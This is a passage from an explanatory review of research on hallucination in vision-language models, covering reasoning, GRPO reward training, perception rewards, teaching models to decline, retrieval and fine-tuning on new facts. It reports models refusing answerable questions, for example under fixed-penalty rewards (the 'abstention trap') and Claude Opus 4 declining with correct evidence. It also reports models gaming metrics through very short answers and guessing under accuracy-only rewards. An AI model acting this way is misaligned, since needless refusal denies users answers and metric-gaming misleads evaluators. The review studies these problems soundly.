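A developer could use these signals to decide when a model should decline to answer. Singal discarded the unresolved POPE questions and the 20% of remaining answers with the longest thinking, which raised accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8% on the 62.7% of questions that were left. The ordinary version reached 96.7% on about the same share of questions when Singal filtered by the uncertainty of its answers instead. Some errors also escape the check, since 11 of the 34 wrong "yes" answers on POPE followed thinking that was less uncertain than the typical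 thinking behind a right answer.

Short thinking isn't always a good sign. Another model in the same study, InternVL3-8B, wrote a chain of thought for only half of the POPE questions. It reported an object that wasn't there in 13.1% of the relevant answers when it skipped thinking, compared with 6.0% when it thought first.

### Do the leading models have this problem?

Most of these experiments used open models with three to nine billion parameters and reasoning chains of a few hundred tokens. Leading models can produce much longer chains, so a steady loss of visual information would be a serious problem for them.

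Longer reasoning slightly improved scores in the available comparisons. In VisRes Bench, raising GPT-5's thinking from low to high effort improved its scores by 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5 points on the three levels. Thinking also helped slightly on the altered images in *CounterCount*. If thinking had weakened attention to the image, scores on those images should have fallen, because the usual count was always the wrong answer.

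Thinking can help a model on average and still do some harm. The models that Tian and colleagues tested also benefited from thinking overall, and the researchers saw the decline only when they stopped the models at several points during the thinking. That test is harder to run on closed models, because their developers usually keep the weights private and show users only a summary of the thinking.

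## What reinforcement learning changes

Thinking can only use what is in a model's weights and input. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so in principle it could teach a model the name of a flower it has never learned. In practice, what it teaches depends on which answers the model tries during training and what is rewarded.

### How group-based training works

The most common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each training question, the model samples a group of *n* answers, often eight. Each answer usually earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage", which is its score relative to the group. The clue-finding method described earlier starts from this same score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

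The table shows the advantages in a group of eight.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A right answer is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls groups with no right answer "zero-advantage groups", because they contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of training. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its original weights, but that penalty contains no information about the right answer.

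### How often a rare fact earns a reward

If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to groups of eight. The last column assumes that the same question appears 15 times during training and that *p* stays constant until the first success.

| How often the model gives the right answer | Groups with a right answer | Chance of any right answer in 15 groups |
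| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1.2% |

A model that answers "freesia" in one attempt out of five will earn a reward for it in most groups of attempts, so training can turn this weak recall into a reliable answer. If the name comes up only once in 10,000 attempts, the model would need about 6,900 attempts at the same photograph for an even chance of producing it.

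Facts with few possible answers are easier to learn this way. A blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so about 2% of groups would contain the right date, and the model could learn it with enough repetition. A flower could have any of many thousands of names, so lucky guesses are much rarer.

### Testing the sampling argument

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning on small language models trained from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice, a hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the puzzles showed a player switching tools at that point, then applied reinforcement learning.

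When the switch from the key to the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, nine of ten training runs with small groups learned to make it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning reduced the small probability those models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. A run had even odds of learning it with about 35 such groups expected, and a 90% chance with about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had been too rare before, so whether an answer is too rare to learn depends on the amount of training.

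However, switching tools is a general habit, and success in any puzzle strengthens it. Most runs that learned the habit applied it to all nine rules tested. In one run, the model learned to use the hammer on a rule for which it had never tried the hammer during training. Learning one fact, such as a flower's name, doesn't strengthen others in this way. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a model would need about 44,000 groups of eight attempts, all about the same flower, to expect 35 successes. The threshold of 35 comes from these puzzles and changes with the training settings, so this is only a rough estimate.

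### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. At *k* = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and at large *k* it shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

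Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the models they started from did better with many attempts (large *k*). On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on geometry diagrams, showed the same pattern on two tests of visual mathematics.

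A made-up example shows how both results can occur together. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Average accuracy then rises from 10.5% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

With so many attempts, a model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest visual problems that each model had solved. For seven of eight problems, both the starting model and the trained one had produced at least one sound solution. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model could solve problems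 that it could not solve before.

#### Replies to this conclusion

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes that the training only improves sampling. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that the training improves reasoning when judged by the steps as well as the final answer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes another objection, that the pattern appears only in fields where the starting model was already well trained.

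Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five text models and three sets of mathematics problems, but the effect varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on one set, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on another. The first set has only 30 problems, so chance may explain part of that rise.

They then ran three rounds of training with a teacher's help. In each round, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models hadn't solved. Some of these may be luck, since the starting models would probably have solved a few with another 256 attempts. With this method, a model can get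 past the limit that Yue and colleagues describe, but the teacher supplied the first examples of success.

This dispute matters more for mathematics than for names and dates. A model can combine familiar steps into a proof it has never written, so reinforcement learning may lead it to new solutions, but it can't work out the name "freesia" that way.

### Rewarding correct recall

Reinforcement learning can still help with facts that a model has stored but seldom produces. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the text model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, having it generate reasoning before each answer. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer response containing the answer earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing.

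The table shows the share of responses whose extracted answer contained the correct answer. The middle column is for a model trained to imitate its own successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before training | Imitating its own successes | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
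| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Only TriviaQA supplied training questions, so the gains on the other tests suggest that the model got better at recall in general. The gains look much larger when only exact matches count (from 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA), but much of that increase comes from the model learning to give short answers. The thinking became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its quality. They note that the model sometimes seemed just to guess better after brief reasoning.

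#### Recall without thinking

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three text models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning first. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training, so the gains can't come from memorised training answers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
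| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Training corrected a model's errors more often when more of these samples were right. Among questions that a model first got wrong, training corrected about 84% of those with at least 65 right samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had made easier to recall.

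Questions the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. This can be reconciled with the sampling argument, because 128 samples can miss a rare correct answer. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt is missing from 128 samples 28% of the time, but would appear at least once in 7.7% of groups of eight. Yang and colleagues did see correct answers to some of these questions appear and become more common during training. GRPO also gives a lone success in a group the largest advantage, which may help explain why training on hard questions helped so much.

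The lack of progress on SimpleQA fits the sampling argument better. The models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy on its obscure questions, and three training runs changed that by less than a point in either direction. WorldVQA, the naming test, also focuses on rare things, so rewarding correct names may have little effect there unless the model already produces them occasionally. Training a model to find recognition clues, as described earlier, raised its WorldVQA score by about two points.

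### Training with the picture removed

Most reinforcement learning for vision-language models uses mathematics problems with diagrams and rewards only the final answer. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from the diagrams. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on about 2,100 geometry problems with parts of the input removed or replaced. In one version they replaced each diagram with a blank image, in another they used a random diagram from another problem, and in a third they kept the diagrams but removed the written question and conditions.

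The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests, with the normal images and text restored.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Written question removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

The larger model gained nearly as much from blank images as from real ones. Its score was slightly higher with random images, but the difference is less than a point and could be chance. The smaller model gained about twice as much from real images as from blank ones, so the pictures contributed to its improvement. For the larger model, blank images also worked nearly as well as real ones with two other training sets.

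Zhang and colleagues also removed the diagrams at test time. Accuracy in the larger model fell from 50.9% to 29.2% before training and from 53.5% to 30.7% after normal training. The model uses the diagrams, but more than half of its gain from training remained without them. One of the four tests sorts problems by how much of the information is in the text. On that test, normal training added 5 points on the most text-heavy problems and less than 2 on those that depend most on the diagram.

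#### Why invented details can earn a reward

A model trained with blank images has to invent the diagram. If it invents a right-angled triangle and happens to reach the right number, it gets the same reward as a model that read a real triangle correctly. At the start of training, the larger model got 9.7% of the geometry problems right with blank images. The experiment used groups of five answers, so up to 40% of groups would contain a right answer, which is enough for the model to learn from.

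Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these responses reason soundly about the written conditions, so rewarding them still teaches useful mathematics. This explains how scores can rise without better vision. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models hallucinated more often when they had a picture.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation. It finds that final-answer rewards depend more on whether the reasoning is right than on whether the model read the image correctly, and recommends adding a reward for perception. The evidence on attention is less clear. In the studies described earlier, reasoning models gave the image less attention than the models they were trained from did, but *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning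 consistently increased attention from the reasoning to the image. The paper does not establish whether the extra attention helps.

### Rewarding a model for finding errors

Rewarding perception directly requires a visual task whose answers a program can check. Long descriptions of images are hard to grade, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, had the model find an error in a description instead of writing the description itself. They took detailed human descriptions, averaging 196 words, and had GPT-4 change one phrase in each to something plausible but false, such as a wrong colour, object or number. Given the image and the altered description, the model had to copy out the false phrase. A program then compared its answer with the phrase GPT-4 had inserted.

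A model can rarely guess the right phrase out of nearly 200 words, and the text alone should give few hints because the false detail is plausible. To do well, the model has to compare the description with the image.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on this task using GRPO. They measured hallucination in descriptions of 500 photographs with CHAIR, which counts mentions of absent objects.

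| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions with an absent object | 28.0% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Absent objects among all objects mentioned | 5.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Average score on eight general tests | 50.6 | 53.0 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

After learning to find errors in descriptions they hadn't written, the models made fewer errors in their own. The improvement was modest, especially in the smaller model, which produced 14 fewer faulty descriptions out of 500. The models also improved on general tests, including mathematics and charts, although most of the training images were ordinary photographs.

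The training didn't improve every kind of perception. On a separate set of 607 altered descriptions, the smaller model got better at finding false colours (from 24% to 46%) and false counts (from 13% to 39%). But both models got worse at finding errors about position and about text in the image, where the larger model fell from 54% to 25%. Wang and colleagues blame an uneven mix of errors in the training data. A reward for perception therefore seems to improve mainly the kinds of perception that the training examples cover well.

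The training fix for visual forgetting described earlier uses the same idea by rewarding a model for judging statements about the image while it thinks.

### Models that say less

A CHAIR score can also fall because a model mentions fewer objects. If a photograph contains five objects, a description that correctly names only one gets a perfect score of 0%, while one that correctly names four and invents a fifth gets a per-object score of 20%. Most people would find the second description more useful.

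Using CHAIR itself as the reward would encourage the first kind of description. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, avoid this with a score based on F1, which combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are present) with recall (the share of present objects that are mentioned):

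F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The one-object description has an F1 of 0.33 and the five-object one has 0.8. With this reward, object hallucination in an older model, InstructBLIP, fell by up to 41% on one set of photographs and 29% on another.

In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add stronger protection by lowering the reward when a response mentions absent objects, covers fewer real objects than the untrained model's description of the same image, or is very short or repetitive. They trained three models on 10,000 photographs with labelled objects. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-4B, they also removed parts of the reward to find out what each part did. The first column of the table comes from one test, and the other two come from another, called AMBER.

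| Version | Descriptions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned | Real objects covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.0% | 8.0% | 74.2% |
| Full SARGO | 34.7% | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| Without the coverage term | 30.7% | 4.1% | 62.3% |
| Without the length and repetition check | 11.0% | 1.7% | 58.0% |

The version without the length check hallucinated much less than full SARGO because its answers were extremely short. Full SARGO reduced hallucination while mentioning slightly more of the real objects, and the other two models showed the same pattern. About a third of each model's descriptions still included something that wasn't in the image.

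#### Penalising only the false words

Ordinary GRPO gives every word in a response the same advantage. If a description of a dog in a park includes a frisbee that isn't there, a negative advantage discourages "dog" as well as "frisbee". When Li and colleagues used their reward with ordinary GRPO, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell only to 45.3%, and coverage on AMBER fell to 71.5%.

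SARGO spreads the penalty unevenly. During training, the model calculates the probability of each word twice, once normally and once with the correct object labels and reference descriptions added to the prompt. Suppose a response has only two words, "dog" and "frisbee", and an advantage of −1. If the added information doubles the probability of "dog" and halves that of "frisbee", "dog" gets −0.5 and "frisbee" gets −2. When the advantage is positive, SARGO reverses the weights, so "dog" gets the larger reward. SARGO uses this weighting only when the response is better than average on both the overall score and the hallucination score, or worse than average on both.

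### Which errors each reward can reach

Suppose a model describes a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier as "Grey Glacier in Chile, with two climbers on the ice", although there are no climbers. A reward like SARGO's would penalise the climbers, because the photograph's labels don't include people. It wouldn't penalise "Grey Glacier" or "Chile", because it checks only whether types of object are present in the photograph. Rewards for perception can therefore reduce visual hallucination, but they don't correct false names or facts unless someone adds the correct names and facts to the check.

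A reward for correctly answering "In which country is this?" would do the opposite. It could correct "Chile" if the model sometimes answers "Argentina", but it would not correct the error about the climbers. It would mostly help with recall failures and weakly learned names. A reward that covers only the answers to geometry problems does not depend on what the model says about the climbers or the country.

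Like right-or-wrong tests, rewards for right answers can encourage guessing, because "I don't know" gets the same advantage as a wrong answer such as "Chile". Higher accuracy after this kind of training doesn't guarantee fewer false statements, because some of the new right answers may come with new wrong ones on questions the model used to decline.

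## Refusal, retrieval and training on new facts

A model that never learned the name "freesia" can avoid giving a wrong name by declining to answer or by looking up the flower. Its developers can also train it on the name. These three remedies test the missing-knowledge view. If each fact were simply present or absent in a model, and the model could detect which, it could stop giving false answers without losing correct ones. Either a reference article or further training on the missing facts should then fix most of the remaining errors.

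### Teaching a model to decline

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to teach two LLaVA-1.5 models where their knowledge boundary lies, meaning the line between questions they can answer reliably from internal knowledge and those they cannot. The questions came from InfoSeek, a large collection of questions about things in photographs, with answers from Wikipedia. Another vision-language model first removed unclear images, vague answers and questions that could be answered just by looking or reading.

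The researchers then had the model answer each question ten times with random sampling. A question counted as known if at least seven answers were right, and as unknown otherwise. They chose a set in which about 60% of the questions were known.

With this threshold, a fact the model recalls six times in ten counts as unknown, just like a fact it never recalls. The label therefore covers unreliable recall as well as missing knowledge, and training teaches the model to decline in both cases.

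Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest training method, teaches the model to imitate the correct answer for questions whose answers it knows and "I don't know" for the rest. Preference training methods such as DPO and ORPO instead compare two responses to the same question and make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The correct answer ranks above a refusal if the model knows the answer, and a refusal ranks above the model's most confident wrong answer if it doesn't.

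The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model without examples in the prompt. All figures are shares of the whole test, so the middle column can't exceed 40%. A response counts as truthful if it is correct or declines an unknown question.

| Training | Correct answers | Unknown questions declined | Truthful in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
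| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning raised the share of truthful responses by almost 20 percentage points but reduced the number of correct answers by a quarter. In one example, the model correctly answered "Norway" before fine-tuning and declined to answer afterward. ORPO kept the number of correct answers steady, but the model declined to answer only about a third of the unknown questions.

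Prompting the untrained model achieved much of the same gain. When Song and colleagues told it to decline if it didn't know the answer, and gave it two examples, the truthful share rose to 57.9% with almost no loss of correct answers. The best trained version reached 67.3% with the same prompt.

The truthful share excludes both false answers and needless refusals, so it doesn't show exactly how far hallucination fell. After fine-tuning, 32.9% of responses were one or the other. At least 25.6 of those 32.9 percentage points came from questions labelled known, because 60% of the questions were known and 34.4% of all responses were correct answers.

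To check whether the model had learned more than a stock phrase, the researchers forced it to write "I don't know" and measured the probability of each word. Before training, the typical probability was about 45% on unknown questions and 41% on known ones. After ORPO, it was 53% and 47%. The gap between the two groups widened but stayed small, and refusing also became more likely on questions the model could answer.

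The training carried over to ScienceQA, a set of science questions, where ORPO raised the truthful share from 56.1% to 63.8% but lowered the share of correct answers from 30.3% to 28.1%. Tests on blurry photographs and medical images are less informative because they count only refusals as truthful, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

### A reward that follows the knowledge boundary

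To stop reinforcement learning from encouraging guesses, developers can give a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In experiments on text models, *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this scoring can teach a model to decline nearly everything.

The problem starts with hard questions. Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two refusals. The average reward is −0.75, so each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as each right answer would get in a group of two right and six wrong. Such groups are common early in training, so refusals spread quickly. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

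In KARL, the reward for declining depends on whether the model can currently answer the question:

| Responses in the group | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | (none occurs) | +1 | −1 |

KARL turns the reward for declining a question into a penalty if the model starts to answer that question correctly during training. Its first stage rewards only right answers on some of the questions, so that the model improves its recall before it learns to decline.

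The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The untrained model had instructions to decline when uncertain.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

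KARL cut wrong answers by more than two-thirds and slightly increased correct ones. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, it lowered the share of wrong answers by 27 points and the share of correct answers by 13.6 points. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. On TriviaQA, an easier question set, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 8.6% and correct answers from 71.6% to 67.9%.

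KARL's test for what a model can answer is also rough. If the model gives the correct answer only once in 100 attempts, that answer will be absent from most groups, so training will usually teach the model to decline even though its weights hold the fact.

### Why hallucination and knowledge need separate scores

Training with the fixed reward cut wrong answers by almost four-fifths, but the model also answered fewer questions correctly than before. It ranks first on hallucination rate and last on accuracy.

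Researchers therefore need to report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Retesting with refusals forbidden, as in the forced-answer scores for WorldVQA, would help show whether a model that now declines a question has lost the fact or still has it. If accuracy returns to its old level when the model has to answer, the training made it decline more often without removing its knowledge.

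### Models that detect a gap and answer anyway

Declining should be easier if a model already has an internal signal that it can't answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) looked for such a signal using 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. Half of the questions can't be answered from the image; one might ask, for example, what is written on the hidden side of a sign.

When the models were only asked to respond, eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. Part of that improvement reflects a greater tendency to reject any question, because the open models also rejected 23% of the answerable questions and the closed models 32%.

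The researchers then compared the average internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B for answerable and unanswerable questions. They used the difference between the two averages to score each question. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one about 90% of the time, even when the prompt didn't mention answerability. The internal states therefore contained information about answerability that the model rarely used in its responses.

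He and Chen trained the model to write a symbol for "answer" or "decline" at the start of each response. After training, it made the right choice on 86.3% of questions, up from 56.7%. The skill transferred poorly to TUBench, a different collection of unanswerable questions, where training raised the share of right choices only from 53.3% to 56.8%.

These questions lack visual evidence, and a model may represent a missing fact differently. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) made LLaVA-1.6 more likely to decline by strengthening internal features linked to refusal. This worked best when the question didn't fit the image and less well when a list of options left out the correct answer. There may be no single internal signal for "I don't know". In the decision-tree study, classifiers could hardly distinguish facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't recall.

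### Looking the fact up

A search adds outside information to the model's input, so the model can reason from what the search finds as well as from what it learned in training. The model can search for a name given in a text question, but to look up the subject of a photograph, it must either name the subject first or match the picture to a similar one that comes with an article.

*Learning to Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between these routes. At each step, the system, DBAgent, can answer, search Wikipedia text, search for a similar image or write a caption to help with the next search. In the training examples, the model searched text if it had recognised the subject but lacked the fact, and searched images if it hadn't recognised it.

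One version, trained on questions from Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA), scored 45.8% on that test, which asks for details about species, landmarks and similar subjects. Another, trained on InfoSeek questions, scored 49.9% on InfoSeek. Without search, the original model scored 20.3% on E-VQA and 23.7% on InfoSeek. Giving it the tools without training raised these scores only to 23.9% and 24.4%, because it answered about two-thirds of the questions without searching. After training on both sets, it answered only 5.4% without searching.

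In *Wiki-R1*, Ning, Qiu and He (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work with retrieved articles. They report scores of 37.1% on E-VQA and 44.1% on a sample of 1,000 InfoSeek questions. When they first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, more than 80% of the training samples provided no learning signal, and only about 10% of the answers were right. Supplying the correct article eased both problems, because putting the missing fact in the prompt led to more answers that could be rewarded. They therefore began training with only the correct passage, then added irrelevant ones, and finally stopped guaranteeing that the correct one was there.

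#### With the right article supplied

Both teams also tested their models with the correct Wikipedia article supplied, so the models did not have to find it. The E-VQA figures here cover only questions that need a single fact. The DBAgent figures are for a version trained on both sets.

| Model | E-VQA, usual setting | E-VQA, right article | InfoSeek, usual setting | InfoSeek, right article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
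| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no search | 21.7% | 78.3% | 23.7% | 41.4% |
| DBAgent | 46.0% | 80.9% | 48.7% | 62.1% |
| Wiki-R1 7B | 41.0% | 69.2% | 47.8% on new questions, 42.3% on new subjects | 68.2% |

On E-VQA, the untrained model did almost as well as DBAgent when given the right article, so DBAgent's advantage came mostly from finding articles. On InfoSeek, training also helped the model use what it found.

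The rise from 21.7% to 78.3% with the same weights is what the missing-knowledge view predicts. But an article would also help a model that knew a fact and failed to recall it, as would the facts GPT-5 supplied in the earlier experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore took questions that DBAgent had answered correctly with the right article and gave them to the original model without it. The original model answered 32.8% of the E-VQA questions and 35.1% of the InfoSeek questions correctly, so it didn't need the article for about a third of them. For the rest, the article supplied something the original model couldn't produce from the photograph alone, though some of those facts may still have been in its weights.

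#### Search still depends on recognition

DBAgent answered 70.4% of questions correctly when it found the right article and 11.4% when it didn't. If *f* is the share of questions for which it finds the article, then

accuracy = 0.704f + 0.114(1 − f)

Its average accuracy of 47% on the two tests implies that *f* is about 60%. Perfect search would raise accuracy to about 70% if the model used the additional articles equally well.

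Finding the right article gets harder as the number of similar subjects grows. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the collection from 10,000 articles to 100,000, accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 63.3% to 48.7%. DBAgent found the right article for 82% of the questions where it made one text search and 66% of those where it made one image search. It chose the method itself, probably using text more often for subjects it recognised. An image search for the Perito Moreno Glacier might return an article about Grey Glacier, which would lead the model to answer "Chile" instead of "Argentina".

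Searching for every question can also do harm. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, trained a model to predict from 30 sampled answers when Qwen-VL-Chat would need a search. On a mixture of question types, searching for 49% of the questions gave a score of 39.9 out of 100, compared with 38.6 for always searching and 34.4 for never searching. Always searching did slightly better on a stricter measure based on word overlap. For describing ordinary photographs, always searching lowered the score from 50.1 to 30.4.

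### When the evidence is incomplete or misleading

A model with a search tool also has to notice when the results don't answer the question. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* with 2,775 questions that four open models had all failed to answer from memory. They told the models to answer only from the supplied evidence and to decline if it was insufficient. Each cell below gives the share of questions answered correctly, then the share answered wrongly. The models declined the rest.

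| Model | No evidence | Right evidence | Right evidence and distractors | Distractors only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 23.7%, 74.8% | 73.1%, 12.6% | 59.5%, 25.5% | 4.1%, 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0%, 65.5% | 59.8%, 13.9% | 51.0%, 20.5% | 1.7%, 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7%, 28.3% | 49.1%, 9.2% | 32.1%, 8.5% | 0.7%, 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.2%, 92.3% | 61.0%, 33.9% | 45.2%, 49.5% | 2.4%, 83.9% |

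Claude Opus 4 made few errors but declined 42% of the questions even when given the right evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always answered, regardless of the evidence. GPT-5 declined only 1.5% of the questions without evidence but 61% with irrelevant evidence. With irrelevant evidence, it also no longer gave most of the answers it could give from memory, partly because it was instructed to use only the evidence. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

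More distractors led to more errors. Ovis2-16B's accuracy fell from 59.8% with one distractor to 35.9% with ten, while its wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 57.6%. Stricter instructions reduced errors, but some models also gave far fewer correct answers. The strictest prompt cut Mistral Small 3.1's wrong answers from 25.4% to 0.9% and its correct answers from 57.7% to 9.2%.

Moratelli and colleagues also conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. When the right evidence was an image, Claude Opus 4 answered 35.3% of questions correctly with image distractors and 28.9% with text distractors. But its wrong answers also fell, from 13.9% to 7.9%, because it declined more often. Keye-1.5-8B showed the same pattern much more strongly. Text distractors made these models discount the correct image, but the models mostly declined to answer rather than repeat the false text.

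### Training on new facts

Teaching the model the fact would remove the need to search each time, but an early experiment on a text model found a serious side effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, an older Google model. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of facts and tested it on other questions.

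| Facts used in training | Accuracy when stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always recalled | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Recalled with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, but after 50 passes through the training data it could reproduce every training answer. By then it had become much worse at recalling other facts. When it was trained on unknown facts, its accuracy on test questions it had always answered correctly before fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

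Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the effect well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the shares of the training set that are known and unknown facts the model has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up half the set lowers accuracy on other questions by about four points. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts. The most useful facts for training were those the model recalled with some prompts but not others, which suggests that fine-tuning is better at improving recall than at adding knowledge.

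#### Why pretraining is different

Pretraining also adds facts by adjusting weights, but under more favourable conditions. A model stores its facts in shared weights, so an update for one fact can disturb others. In pretraining, new facts appear among a huge variety of other text, and later passages can repair the disturbance. Many facts also recur in different wordings. Brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of new facts provides little of this variety or repetition. It may also teach the model to answer confidently without knowledge, because it trains the model to give confident answers to questions for which it has no stored fact.

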